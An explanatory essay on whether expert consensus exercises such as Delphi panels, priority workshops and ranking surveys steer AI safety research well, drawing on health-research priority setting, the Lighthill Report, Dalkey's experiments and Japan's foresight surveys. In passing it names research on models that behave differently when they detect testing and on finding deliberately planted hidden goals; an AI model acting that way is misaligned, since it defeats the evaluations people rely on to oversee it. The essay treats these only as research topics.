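# Do expert consensus exercises steer safety research agendas well?

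## What expert consensus exercises are and how they could steer research

In May 2026, more than 100 people from universities, AI companies, governments and civil society groups met in Singapore to agree on which problems in AI safety research should come first. According to *International Scientific Exchange 2026*, the event page from the Singaporean government agency IMDA, they were to update the Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities from a similar meeting the year before.

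A *consensus exercise* is an organised attempt to get a group of experts to agree on research priorities or rank them jointly. Such exercises are common in medicine. Yoshida (2016), in *Approaches, tools and methods used for setting priorities in health research*, found 165 of them in the biomedical literature from 2001 to 2014, including 34 from 2014, on subjects from tuberculosis to nursing. Whether they steer research well depends on whether the experts judged correctly, whether anyone followed them, and what other work lost out as a result. These questions need separate answers, because a field can adopt a poor list of priorities or ignore a good one.

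AI safety research is technical work meant to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm. Some researchers test whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon, or whether it behaves differently when it can tell that it is being tested. Others try to make systems pursue the goals their developers intended (alignment), work out from a model's internals how it reaches its answers (interpretability), or monitor and restrain systems that nobody fully trusts (control). Security engineers try to stop thieves from copying the models. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) divided the technical field, which they call AI reliability and security, into 105 areas. No single researcher knows all 105 well, which is the usual reason for consulting a group.

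### Panels, workshops, statements and surveys

A *Delphi panel* is an anonymous expert survey that runs over several rounds, with the group's earlier answers shown before each new round. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the method for forecasting technology. The organisers pick people with relevant knowledge and, in the traditional version, use the first round to collect their ideas, which the panellists then score. Each panellist then sees the group's average vote, compares it with their own, and may change their mind, as Logullo, van Zuuren and colleagues (2024) explain in *ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document (ACCORD) explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting such work in medicine. The panel produces a list of items with the level of agreement on each, and the organisers decide how much agreement counts as consensus.

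Anonymity is meant to stop senior or forceful panellists from swaying the others, but Logullo and colleagues point out that it also means nobody has to answer for a vote. Disagreement appears as spread in the scores, and the feedback tends to reduce it. Critics suspect that some of this reduction comes only from pressure to conform. *Exploring perceived barriers, drivers, impacts and the need for evaluation*, a study of public involvement in health research, cites the complaint that Delphi forces consensus and gives panellists no room to explain themselves. The study's own panel was redesigned to look for conflict as well as agreement. Whether converging panels also become more accurate is a separate question. Panels also lose participants. In an obesity research panel that Logullo and colleagues use as an example, 96 experts were invited, 36 finished the first round and 26 finished the third.

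An *agenda-setting workshop* is a meeting that produces a list of research questions or priorities. Participants need not be researchers. The James Lind Alliance, a British body, brings together patients, carers and clinicians, and deliberately excludes drug companies and researchers who don't belong to one of those three groups. *Ethics and health research priority setting* (Millum, Sandman and Pinxten, 2024) describes its procedure. The organisers gather questions from guidelines, reviews and surveys, remove those already answered, and usually end up with 60 or 70. They use another survey to cut these to 20 or 30. Between 12 and 30 people then meet, debate the remaining questions in small groups and agree on ten.

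Workshop participants discuss their disagreements face to face, which lets them explain their reasons but also lets confident speakers get their way. Some organisers guard against this with the nominal group technique, in which participants think up ideas in silence, take turns offering them one at a time, and vote only after the group has clarified them. The final top ten still does not show how close the eleventh question came to being included.

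A *consensus statement* is a document, endorsed by many experts, that sets out what their field agrees on. Typically a small group drafts it and circulates it for comment. When someone objects, the drafters mostly soften or drop the sentence, so the final text contains what nobody objected to strongly enough to refuse. *Delphi*, a paper on reaching agreement in transplant medicine, sets a stricter standard. General agreement short of unanimity counts as consensus if the organisers have considered every comment, told each objector what they did about the objection and why, and let members change their votes afterwards. Readers of a statement can rarely check whether its drafters did any of this. Experts can also agree on a list more easily than on its order. In 2026, the contributors in Singapore endorsed a common set of research problems but did not all agree on how to rank them.

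The *expert ranking survey* involves no meeting and no repeated rounds. O'Brien and colleagues invited 515 researchers, many of whom had written key papers in the areas on their list, and 53 answered. Respondents picked the categories they knew and rated, on a five-point scale, how far they agreed with two statements about each area. The first was that solving the area's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI. The second was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress. This statement addresses *tractability*, which is how much progress a given amount of money and time is likely to produce. Each area's score was the product of its two averages. Respondents couldn't see each other's answers or revise their own, so their disagreement is preserved in the spread around each average. The drawback is that some areas got few responses.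 Some averages rest on three people, and 29 of the 105 areas drew too few answers to rank at all.

The most common method in Yoshida's count, from the Child Health and Nutrition Research Initiative, works in much the same way. It accounts for 26 per cent of the exercises, against 24 per cent for Delphi. Experts propose research options and score them independently on criteria such as whether researchers could answer the question and how much disease the answer might prevent. People outside the field can weight the criteria. Yoshida notes that research already under way affects the scores, which is a weakness if the exercise is meant to find neglected ideas. In another 19 per cent of exercises, the organisers followed no named method but combined interviews with group discussion, and gave few details of either.

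### Neighbours and borderline cases

In a consensus exercise, experts consider what a field should work on, whereas grant reviewers consider whether a particular applicant and plan deserve money. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) explains that Britain's Science Research Council, a public funder, already had many recommendations on individual applications in artificial intelligence. The council commissioned this outside report because it wanted a view of the whole field.

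We can check a forecast against later events, but no later event directly settles a research priority, because it is a claim about what others ought to do. Setting priorities can still involve forecasting. The tractability question in the survey by O'Brien and colleagues is a conditional forecast, which a funder could test by spending the $10 million and seeing what the research produced.

Millum and colleagues distinguish explicit priority setting, where people know that they are dividing up a scarce resource, from implicit priority setting, where a researcher claims only to be pursuing an interesting question or a funder claims only to back the best science. Enough implicit choices in the same direction can concentrate a field on one fashionable topic, even if nobody has drawn up a list of priorities. A field that holds no consensus exercises therefore still has priorities, and a fair assessment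 of an exercise compares its results with the priorities that would have emerged without it.

The report that the Science Research Council commissioned is harder to classify. James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician from outside AI, spent two months on it and named 51 people whose work or comments he had drawn on. He saw respectable progress in automation and in computer models of the nervous system, but little good reason to fund the work meant to connect them, which he labelled "building robots". He called this a "highly personal view", and the council printed it with comments from four other scientists, but many readers took it as a verdict on the field. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, notes that people have long seen the report's criticisms as a major cause of the slowdown in British AI research that followed.

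Lighthill's report was not a consensus exercise, since nobody asked those 51 people to agree on anything, and at least two of them, Donald Michie and John McCarthy, rejected its account in print. It is still relevant because a funder and a research community can react to one person's opinion much as they would to a panel's. When a funder shapes the advice it then follows, the advice also gets credit for a decision the funder had already partly made. Agar shows that the council gave Lighthill a preliminary steer, which the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) describes as quite a strong one.

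Experts who sign a review of what researchers have found so far are vouching for the evidence, not setting priorities. If the review ends in a list of open problems, it matters whether the signatories endorsed that list as a claim about what should come next, or each just wrote a chapter. The International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs, is mainly an assessment of evidence. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, from the Singapore Conference on AI, builds on that report, but its stated purpose is to identify and prioritise research areas. O'Brien and colleagues class both documents as descriptive overviews because neither explicitly ranks research directions. That seems too strict, because a group that agrees on a list of priorities has already told funders where to look, even if it doesn't rank them.

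### Four routes from a list to a laboratory

A list of priorities affects research only when somebody acts on it, most directly when a funder copies it into a call for proposals. When she opened the Singapore meeting, the country's digital minister welcomed offers of funding for the projects that participants had prioritised, but she named no funder or sum (Teo, 2026, *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*). A firmer example comes from multi-agent safety, the study of what can go wrong when many AI systems deal with one another. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety*, a 2026 call issued jointly with the funder Schmidt Sciences, cites earlier papers, several of them research agendas, and offers up to $1 million per project. Small teams wrote most of those papers, so the case shows how a written agenda can attract funding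 but is weaker evidence about consensus.

Newcomers can also choose their topics from the list. A doctoral student can't properly assess 105 areas alone, but can rely on a list backed by respected experts. O'Brien and colleagues give this as a reason for their survey, arguing that without guidance, new entrants and funders may follow the most visible labs and the prevailing approaches, and crowd out less publicised work that would do more good. They do not measure whether newcomers behave this way, or whether a ranking changes their behaviour. A ranking might create the next prevailing approach. Its influence on newcomers is also hard to trace, since few students write down why they picked a thesis topic.

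Reviewers can use an agenda to judge proposals. *The Science of Trustworthy AI*, Schmidt Sciences' research agenda for 2026, draws on advice from experts in universities, industry and nonprofits, and its questions help applicants judge which projects are in scope. The funder also welcomes proposals that don't match any question word for word, provided they clearly serve the aim of a section, but those applicants have to make that extra argument. Millum and colleagues observe that journals can have a similar influence by encouraging papers on "high-priority" topics.

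Finally, governments cite the list. *Strengthening global AI Safety*, a government-side article on the OECD's AI policy website, presents the 2025 Singapore document as the shared priorities of over 100 experts from 11 countries. A citation doesn't direct funding by itself, but it can give officials a reason to use slower ways of steering research. Millum and colleagues list several: governments train future researchers, invest in infrastructure and set agendas that they encourage others to follow.

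### Why safety research may depend on these exercises more

In most of engineering, work that improves a product attracts money whether or not a panel has endorsed it. Market demand does less to support safety research, because much of the harm it aims to prevent would fall on people who are neither the company nor its customers. O'Brien and colleagues add that a developer may gain from understating what its model can do, in order to meet regulatory standards, and then has little reason to pay for better ways of finding hidden abilities. Some companies do this research anyway. In its multi-agent call, Schmidt Sciences expects market forces to deal with some problems and leave others unaddressed. Teo is more hopeful, arguing that businesses need confidence in AI before they build it into important systems, so safety helps to sell it. That is plausible for everyday reliability, where customers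 notice failures, but less so for rare disasters, which they may not foresee.

Independent work also has few funders. O'Brien and colleagues discuss four promising areas in detail and name the grant-maker Open Philanthropy among the funders of all four. They name the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Future of Life Institute and the investor Jaan Tallinn once each. Health research, by contrast, draws on governments, international bodies, foundations and drug companies, so a panel that misleads one funder leaves many others unaffected. An exercise that persuades a funder as prominent as Open Philanthropy could redirect a good part of the independent work, for better or worse.

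Time may also be short. O'Brien and colleagues report that heads of leading AI companies have suggested that AI could match human performance across a wide range of domains within two to five years. If so, the field doesn't have time to try every idea in turn and see what works, so somebody has to choose beforehand. But the survey asked about progress within two years, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that this framing disadvantages slower lines of work. If AI takes longer than the company heads suggest, the field will have given up some of that slower work unnecessarily.

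The last difference is that success is harder to measure in AI safety research. Health researchers can ask how much a project would reduce the burden of a disease, because people count cases and deaths. AI safety research succeeds by preventing accidents and attacks. O'Brien and colleagues define severe harm as more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage, and nobody can count how many events of that size research has prevented. Nuclear and aircraft engineers face the same difficulty, though they have decades of accident records to learn from. With so little feedback from results, the choice of research depends more on expert opinion, and it is harder to find out when the experts are wrong.

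## How to judge whether an exercise chose well

To judge whether a panel chose well, we might ask whether its predictions came true, whether the topics it named led to useful results, whether anyone worked on them, whether people would have done that work anyway, or whether the whole field got more from its funding. Each question has its own measure, and a panel can do well on one and badly on another, so praise for a panel's "track record" means little until we know which measure the speaker means.

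### Five measures

*Forecast accuracy* is how closely the experts' predictions match what happens. Measuring it requires predictions specific enough to check, such as a year or a probability. Japan's government has surveyed experts about future technology roughly every five years since 1971. In the sixth survey, experts predicted that somebody would clone livestock from an ordinary body cell in 2015. Scientists announced Dolly the sheep in February 1997, just after the survey (Yokoo, 2011, *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*). The experts' date was 18 years too late, although the survey had identified a technology that worked.

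A panel's *hit rate* is the share of its priorities that later produced useful results. A panel can get a high hit rate through good judgement or by naming only topics that were already likely to succeed. To tell which, we need to know how often the topics it didn't choose succeeded.

*Uptake* is the amount of research on the named priorities that follows the exercise, measured in grants, papers or people. In 2008, a workshop of conservation scientists and practitioners agreed on 100 priority questions for protecting biodiversity. *Ten-year assessment of the 100 priority questions for global biodiversity conservation*, by Jucker, Wintle and colleagues, reports that other publications had cited the workshop's paper 229 times by July 2016, and that 70 of those citations specifically justified research on a topic the paper named.

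*Additionality* is the part of that research that would not have happened without the exercise. The 70 citations can't measure it, because a researcher who has already chosen a topic has good reason to cite the list as evidence that the topic is important.

*Portfolio yield* is the amount of useful results that a field gets from all its money and people, across all its lines of work. It is the only one of the five measures that counts losses, such as a project that closed because its funder moved to a topic on the list. An exercise with high uptake and high additionality can still lower the yield if it moves money from better work to worse.

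Japan's surveys may have had good hit rates but little influence on policy. Assessors judged that between 66 and 73 per cent of the topics in each of the first four surveys had come about at least in part, which is the closest available measure of a hit rate. In *Perceptions of Domain Experts on Impact of Foresight on Policy-Making*, Yoda asked participants in later surveys how much these had influenced policy. Only 11 per cent of those from the sixth survey thought the influence was at least moderately strong, and almost 80 per cent of respondents thought it was insufficient. One panel member complained that the country had a system for authorising such reports but none for using them. The contrast is only suggestive, because Yoda collected opinions, and these were about later surveys than the ones with known hit rates.

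### Ten lines out of forty

A good hit rate can mislead when funders follow a panel's advice, because the extra money may explain why the panel's choices succeeded more often. In an invented example, a panel names 10 of 40 possible lines of work, and funders give each named line three times as much money as each unnamed one. Years later, 6 of the 10 named lines have succeeded (60 per cent), compared with 12 of the 30 unnamed lines (40 per cent).

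| | Named lines | Unnamed lines |
|---|---|---|
| Number of lines | 10 | 30 |
| Money per line | 3 units | 1 unit |
| Total money | 30 units | 30 units |
| Successes | 6 | 12 |
| Share that succeeded | 60% | 40% |
| Successes per unit of money | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The two groups cost the same, and the unnamed one produced twice as many results.

More money should improve any line's chances, so a fairer comparison would give the unnamed lines three units each. Suppose each unit buys one independent attempt. An unnamed line then has a 40 per cent chance of success per attempt, and the chance that all three fail is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22 per cent. It would therefore succeed about 78 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for the named lines. On this assumption, the panel picked worse lines than the ones it left out, and the named lines did better only because they received more money.

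The assumption may be wrong. Some research needs an expensive instrument or a large team before it produces anything, so it might fail with one or two units and succeed with a third. The panel could then have been right both to name that line of research and to judge that it needed more than the others.

A funder also can't use the table to decide where to put the sixty-first unit. Its bottom row gives the average yield of money already spent, which may differ from the yield of the next unit. Perhaps the 12 unnamed successes were the easy ones and the remaining 18 lines are dead ends, while the four named lines that failed are each one unit short of a result. Four more units would then produce four successes on the panel's list and almost nothing elsewhere. The reverse is equally possible. Models of how to divide researchers among rival approaches likewise depend on the gain from adding one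 more person.

The next project a funder adds can be worth less than the average project it already supports. In 2009 an American stimulus law gave the National Institutes of Health (NIH), a large public funder of medical research, more money than it had expected. *Project selection in NIH* (Park, Lee and Kim, 2015) compared the projects NIH added with those it supported from its regular budget. The regular projects were better on average, both in papers per project and in the impact of those papers, so anyone who judged the extra money by the usual average would have expected too much from it. Lower-ranked projects can still be valuable. Clancy, in *What if the NIH had been 40% smaller?*, describes an analysis of the grants that a 40% smaller budget would have eliminated between 1980 and 2007. More than half of the new drugs it examined, all approved this century, cite at least one publication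 that those grants funded. A citation doesn't prove that the drug depended on the work, but the share is large for research that would have been cut first.

Results also differ in value. If a typical success among the named lines was worth three of the others, the panel's 30 units produced the equivalent of 18 ordinary results, compared with 12 for the other lines, and its choice looks good again. The two groups break even if a named success is worth two of the others. A UK government report on evaluating research programmes lists as one of the main difficulties that a few projects may account for most of the benefit. With only 6 successes in one group and 12 in the other, a single outstanding result could reverse the conclusion.

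### Why the records mislead

In the example, we know what every research line received and what came of it. Real records are worse, and several of their flaws make the panel's choices look better than they were.

A topic may succeed partly because a panel named it, so a panel's hit rate alone is not enough to judge its foresight. Earlier writers on the Japanese surveys, whom Yoda reviews, argued that the surveys gave scientists and engineers targets and so helped bring about the predicted technologies. If so, the surveys' record reflects influence as well as foresight. Yoda's respondents thought the influence was small, in which case the record owes more to foresight, or to technology that was coming anyway.

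Research that gets no funding produces no results to measure, so a panel's worst omissions may never show up. Researchers who study grant review have the same problem. If funded applicants do better than rejected ones, that may be because the reviewers chose well or because money helps. *Does peer review choose the best science?* addresses this by comparing only funded projects, 137,215 NIH grants from 1980 to 2008, to see whether those with better review scores produced more. Researchers could test a ranked list of priorities in a similar way if the items at the top and bottom received about the same funding. This would show only how well the experts ranked the funded items. It would not assess the ideas they left out, which matter most if the worry is that these exercises keep neglected work from getting funded.

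Exercises also tend to name topics that are already growing. Suppose the number of papers published each year on a topic doubles every four years, and a panel names the topic when that number is 100. Four years later it is 200. Uptake looks excellent, but additionality is zero because the existing trend would have brought the number to 200 anyway.

Experts may favour such topics without meaning to. Jucker and colleagues asked 222 conservation scientists and practitioners to rate the relevance of questions from the 2008 list, and respondents tended to give higher ratings to the questions they knew best. The least familiar theme, technological change, also got the lowest ratings. Higher-rated questions had attracted more review papers, though the correlation was weak (0.29). Jucker and colleagues could not tell whether researchers had studied the most pressing problems or respondents had come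 to value what others had already studied.

Finally, a priority can be so vague that it cannot fail. If a panel asks for research to "make AI systems more transparent", almost any published work on the subject will count as success. A panel that asks for a method of finding deliberately planted hidden goals in nine models out of ten by 2028 can turn out to be wrong. The Institute for Future Technology's *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2023) reports that about 70 per cent of 1,596 topics from the Japanese surveys of the 1990s had been realised. That figure includes "partly realised" topics, a category that allowed for topics that were unclearly defined but had come about to some degree.

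An exercise's success rate can depend heavily on whether partly realised topics count as successes. Twenty years after the fifth survey, assessors classed 10 per cent of its topics as realised and another 58 per cent as partly realised, according to the Institute for Future Technology's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011). Either 10 or 68 per cent would therefore be a fair success rate to report. The institute has also run the surveys since the 1980s, so it has an interest in how they look. This doesn't show that the scoring was biased, but it is a reason to want outside scorers.

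### What a good test would need

A good test starts with a full list of the ideas the panel considered and rejected. Some organisers could supply most of that list. *Two decades of the CHNRI method (2006–2025)* reports that experts scored 4,282 research ideas, about 86 per exercise, in the first 50 exercises that used the Child Health and Nutrition Research Initiative's scoring method. The experts had submitted about 10,000 ideas, but the organisers merged duplicates and discarded ideas they considered poorly framed. An unusual idea may look poorly framed to people who haven't met it before, so the test would also need a record of these early cuts.

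An evaluation also needs funding figures from before and after the exercise, for both the named topics and a comparison group. The best comparison topics are those the panel left out that had been about as large as the named topics and growing about as fast. If funding for the named topics rises from $10 million a year to $18 million, while funding for the comparison topics rises from $10 million to $15 million, an evaluator would attribute $3 million of the $8 million increase to the exercise. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that funding for both groups would have grown by the same amount without the exercise.

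The exercise may have taken money from the comparison topics, in which case the calculation overstates how much the named topics gained. Suppose both groups would have reached $16 million without the exercise. The named topics then gained $2 million and the others lost $1 million, but the calculation gives a gain of $3 million and no loss. An evaluator who suspects crowding out, where an exercise moves resources from one line of work to another, therefore needs some comparison topics that draw on different funders.

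The organisers should also set a scoring date and define success before any results come in. Otherwise supporters can always say that a failed priority needs more time, and critics can score it too early. It would help if the scorers didn't know which topics the panel had named.

Few evaluations come near this standard. Frontier Economics' *Counterfactuals for Research and Innovation Evaluation* (2024), a review for the British public funder UKRI, stresses that evaluators have to compare a programme with what would have happened without it, and that this is hard to do well. According to UKRI, the review found more evaluations with such comparisons for innovation programmes than for research. The effects of consensus exercises are even harder to isolate, because technology foresight is only one of several influences on policy, as *Evaluation of national foresight activities* (2006) points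 out.

Most organisers don't check whether their exercise chose well. Bryant, Sanson-Fisher and colleagues (2014), in *Health research priority setting in selected high income countries*, reviewed 11 exercises and found that none had systematically assessed its outcomes. They relied on what each exercise had published about itself, so they may have missed later follow-up. More recently, researchers interviewed for *‘It's Powerful’ The impact of involving children and young people* had drawn up agendas for child health research but hardly tracked whether new studies followed. None of the teams had searched the literature since publishing.

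When somebody does check, they usually use one measure. The South African province of KwaZulu-Natal set health research priorities in 2013, and Khumalo, Desai and colleagues (2020), in *Prioritising health research in KwaZulu-Natal*, compared them with the research done at its public health facilities from January 2014 to March 2017. A fixed window like this is a sound way to count uptake, but showing any change would require a comparable count from before 2013. For Britain's Foresight programme, Dunleavy, Bastow and Tinkler (2008), in *The impact and value of the Foresight research programme*, used interviews, a survey and web searches. About half of the survey's respondents agreed that the programme's model worked well and about one in ten disagreed. This shows that people liked the programme, but it doesn't show what research would have looked like without it.

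Researchers could properly test at least one exercise in AI safety, the survey by O'Brien and colleagues. It started from a full list of areas, and its two-year question suggests when to score the results. They still lack a record of how much money each area received before and after the survey.

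## Delphi panels and the accuracy of their forecasts

The Delphi method began as a way of forecasting technology, so its panels have made many predictions with specific dates that we can compare with what happened. Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer, researchers at the RAND Corporation, introduced its repeated rounds of questions with feedback in 1953. The method spread after 1964, when Helmer and T. J. Gordon, a RAND consultant, published forecasts for up to fifty years ahead on subjects from automation to the next major war.

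### How a panel arrives at a date

Delphi organisers start by choosing the panel. For *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964) approached about 150 people for six panels. Only 82 answered at least one questionnaire, and just over half of those were RAND staff or consultants. Each panel received four questionnaires, about two months apart.

In the first round, the panel on scientific breakthroughs listed inventions that the world urgently needed and could plausibly have within fifty years. The organisers merged and trimmed these suggestions to 49 items. In the second round, each panellist estimated how likely each item was to arrive in each of several periods. The organisers used these estimates to work out the year by which each panellist gave each item an even chance of having arrived.

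The organisers then put the panellists' years in order. The middle year is the median, and the two quartiles mark off the middle half of the answers. For reliable weather forecasts, the median was 1975 and the quartiles were 1972 and 1988, so a quarter of the panel expected them by 1972 and another quarter didn't expect them until after 1988.

The panellists then received feedback and revised their forecasts. The organisers decided that the panel already agreed well enough on ten items, and asked only whether anyone strongly objected. They picked 17 of the rest to pursue, reworded some, and asked panellists who differed from the majority to give reasons. On the chemical control of hereditary defects, the interquartile range narrowed from 1982–2033 to 1989–2015. On socially accepted drugs for controlling personality, the median forecast moved from 2050 to 2000. Gordon and Helmer couldn't tell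 how much the feedback had contributed to these changes, because the wording and the panel's membership had changed too.

A Delphi panel has no natural end, so the organisers need a stopping rule. Gordon and Helmer stopped after four rounds and dropped items along the way once agreement seemed satisfactory. Japan's government surveys use two rounds. Other panels continue until the answers stabilise or reach a chosen level of agreement. The problem with waiting for agreement is that panellists can reach it by giving in to the majority as well as by changing their minds for good reasons.

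An invented example shows how a Delphi panel can go wrong. Seven experts estimate how many years a technology will take, and only expert A gives the right answer, 6.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | Median | Quartiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 6 | 12 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 18 | 24 | 15 | 12 and 18 |
| Second round | 11 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 19 | 15 | 13 and 17 |

After seeing the median, A assumes that the others know something and moves to 11. The answers now span 8 years instead of 18, so the panel looks more certain, but its median is still 9 years off. The average expert's error is also still 9 years, because the gains by F and G cancel the losses by A and B. Someone who reads only the final result can't tell that anyone answered 6. If the right answer had been 15, however, the same revisions would have made four of the experts more accurate and none less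 accurate. Whether feedback helps therefore depends on how often the middle of the group is closer to the truth than the people at its edges.

### Dalkey's experiments

In 1968 Dalkey set out to measure the accuracy of Delphi panels. *The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) explains that the experiments needed questions whose answers people didn't know but could estimate sensibly, such as how many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965. The subjects were mostly students at the University of California, Los Angeles. After each round they saw the median and quartiles of the answers, and answered again.

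Between the first and second rounds, the group's median became more accurate on 89 questions, became less accurate on 51 and stayed the same on 80. Losses did not outnumber gains in any of the eleven groups, so the improvement was probably not luck. But the method is a modest aid, because 36 per cent of the medians that changed became less accurate.

In Dalkey's explanation, the people who did not revise their answers tended to be near the median and were more accurate on average. When the others moved towards the middle, they were therefore usually moving towards better-informed people. This accounts for only part of the improvement, and moving towards the median would reduce the accuracy of someone like expert A, who is far from the median and right.

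The students also moved much more readily towards the median than towards the right answer. Dalkey found that the spread of answers shrank by more than the gain in accuracy justified, and that when a group's first median was very close to the right answer, revision tended to make the median worse. Wide disagreement in the first round was a fair sign of a large error, but after feedback the same amount of disagreement went with a larger error. A narrow range in a final Delphi report is therefore weaker evidence of accuracy than the same range among people who have not seen each other's answers.

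Dalkey found that panellists were no more accurate than a control group when those with outlying answers gave reasons and these were passed on. When two groups of five answered twenty questions, half by discussion and half by questionnaire, the questionnaire answers were closer on 13 and the discussion answers on 7, a difference too small to rule out chance. Dalkey also cites a study by Campbell in which graduate students forecast 16 economic indices. Delphi groups were more accurate on 13 of them, and groups free to use any method were more accurate on 2.

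Campbell's students had to make predictions, whereas the number of telephones in Africa in 1965 was already a fact. Some participants had relevant knowledge that the group could pool, but nobody in 1964 had comparable knowledge of the year 2000. Dalkey had some evidence that people answer factual and forecasting questions in similar ways, but wanted better-controlled tests. The experiments also concerned matters of fact, while a panel that ranks research priorities has to judge what is valuable as well as what is likely.

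### Sackman's critique and the replies

By the early 1970s, organisations had published hundreds of Delphi studies. Harold Sackman, also at RAND, examined about 150 and recommended that companies and governments stop using the method until somebody had validated it. His central charge, in *Delphi Assessment* (1974), was that Delphi produces "manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus". On this view, organisers make panellists converge by repeatedly showing them where the majority stands, then present the result as agreement among experts.

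Sackman also complained that organisers had no consistent definition of an expert, and that in many cases experts and laypeople gave indistinguishable answers. Questions were often so vague that nobody could interpret the replies, and panellists made snap judgements on complicated issues. Above all, hardly anyone compared the forecasts with an independent standard. Sackman wanted social scientists to replace Delphi with properly tested questionnaires. However, he did not systematically compare Delphi with rival forecasting methods, and he conceded that the unreliability of most Delphi results was "suggested, but not proven".

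Helmer dismissed Sackman's critique as a vituperative attack based mostly on misconception, and the journal *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* devoted an issue to responses in 1975. In *The Utility of Long-Term Forecasting*, Helmer (1977) offered the kind of evidence that Sackman had found missing. Robert Ament had checked earlier Delphi forecasts and found that, of the events panels had given a 60 per cent chance of happening by the time he checked, about 60 per cent had happened.

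That is a good result, but the comparison dates from 1970 and involves studies from 1964 and 1969, so it can only have covered events that panellists expected soon. Helmer, who co-wrote the 1964 forecasts, did not say how many events the comparison included. Probabilities can also match outcomes without being very useful. If 60 per cent of the events on a list happen, a panel that gave each a 60 per cent chance will score perfectly without helping a planner decide which ones to prepare for.

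Controlled comparisons provided a better test, and Rowe and Wright (1999) reviewed them in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*. Delphi did better than combining separate individual estimates in 12 of 16 studies, worse in 2 and about the same in 2. It did better than ordinary discussion groups in 5 comparisons, worse in 1 and about the same in 2. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that it did better than other structured group methods.

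This undermines Sackman's strongest conclusion, because if convergence were only group suggestion, Delphi should not beat an average of independent answers so often. But Dalkey's results show that group suggestion and real improvement can happen together, and a count of wins does not measure the size of the improvements. *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique* (1999), published alongside the review, notes that there were few validation studies and that these often did not report the test conditions, which makes it hard to know which part of the procedure helps.

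Organisations kept using Delphi regardless, including for a 2026 study of AI risks. Japan's National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP) has run the country's Delphi surveys since the fifth. In its invitation to the twelfth survey (2024), NISTEP asked experts about 836 topics up to 2055, still in two rounds.

### Japan's long record

The Japanese surveys are the best available test of long-range Delphi forecasts, because no other country has run such surveys without interruption for so long. The first, in 1971, covered 644 topics and the fifth, in 1992, covered 1,149. Panels of experts later judged that about 70 per cent of the topics in the first five surveys had been realised. In its 2010 review, written in Japanese, the institute takes this as a sign that the method is reasonably reliable.

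The figure overstates the experts' success because it counts partly realised topics as successes and ignores when topics were realised. Yokoo explains that the assessors did not compare predicted years with actual ones because it was often difficult to say exactly when a topic had been realised. A technology that experts expected to arrive in 1980 and that arrived in 2005 therefore counts as a success, although a 25-year error would have been serious for a funder deciding what to support in the next five years.

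The Institute for Future Technology, which studied the results under contract, separates full from partial realisation about twenty years after each survey:

| Survey | Year assessed | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (1971) | 1989 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| Second (1977) | 1994 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| Third (1982) | 1999 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| Fourth (1987) | 2004 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
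| Fifth (1992) | 2009 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

The share of fully realised topics fell with every survey, but this doesn't necessarily mean the experts got worse. From the third survey on, the organisers asked more often about scientific explanations and about whether a technology would come into wide use. Wide use depends on society as well as engineering, and assessors found it hard to score, so they often chose "partly realised". The few fully realised topics in the fifth survey were also ones its experts had rated as important, whereas many of the important topics in the first survey had failed.

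Kuroki and Yokoo's *Evaluation of long-term perspectives on S&T* (NISTEP, 2023) extended the record to the sixth and seventh surveys. According to the Institute for Future Technology, researchers first looked for press releases and news articles showing that a topic had been realised, then surveyed experts about the doubtful cases and took the results to specialists for a final decision. This method is more traceable than asking a panel for its impression. The resulting figure of about 70 per cent has the same weakness as the older one, although the pool of topics was slightly harder because, from the fifth survey, it included only 147 topics that assessors had earlier marked as unrealised.

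Some forecasts were badly wrong. In 1992, experts expected an HIV vaccine by 2003 and practical treatments to stop cancer spreading by 2007. Assessors judged both unrealised and attributed this to technical difficulty. Yokoo notes that each new survey has pushed back the date for preventing the spread of cancer, and the ninth put the clinical use of a suitable drug at 2032. Other forecasts failed because a different technology met the need. Experts had predicted an international network based on ISDN, a digital telephone standard, by 2004, but an alternative overtook it. About 30 per cent of the unrealised topics in the fourth and fifth surveys failed at least partly for this reason.

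The experts' answers contained information about which technologies were closer, even where their dates were unreliable. Yokoo reports that topics they expected early were realised more often than topics they expected late. Yokoo also reports that topics they considered unimportant were generally realised less often, but this pattern is harder to interpret, since topics that experts think important may also attract more money.

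### The minority that a median leaves out

Just before the announcement of Dolly the sheep, experts in the sixth survey forecast that livestock would be cloned from body cells in 2015. They had ample warning that cloning might be possible, since experts had considered a form of animal cloning in the first survey, 26 years earlier. Yokoo uses the case to illustrate a general weakness of Delphi, that a median can hide the opinions of a minority who turn out to be right. The illustration isn't ideal, because Yokoo doesn't report that any respondent predicted an earlier date, and the whole panel may have been surprised.

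A clearer case comes from 1986. A few months before the discovery of high-temperature superconductors, some respondents to a Japanese survey suggested in comments that such a breakthrough might come early. Yokoo and Koshiba (2016), in *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight*, explain that the combined result could not reflect these comments. Partly for this reason, the organisers of the tenth survey, held in 2014, based their main analysis on first-round answers, before feedback could move respondents towards agreement.

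Yokoo and Koshiba compared two rounds of a real national survey to see what feedback does. The median date for achieving a technology moved on 28 per cent of the 932 topics, usually to a later year. The gap between the quartiles narrowed on 41 per cent of topics, and on 57 per cent when the question was when society would adopt the technology. Only 45 per cent of the first-round respondents returned, so some of the change could have come from losing the others. But among the people who answered twice, about 11 per cent of answers on technical dates moved closer to the most common answer, while just under 5 per cent moved away.

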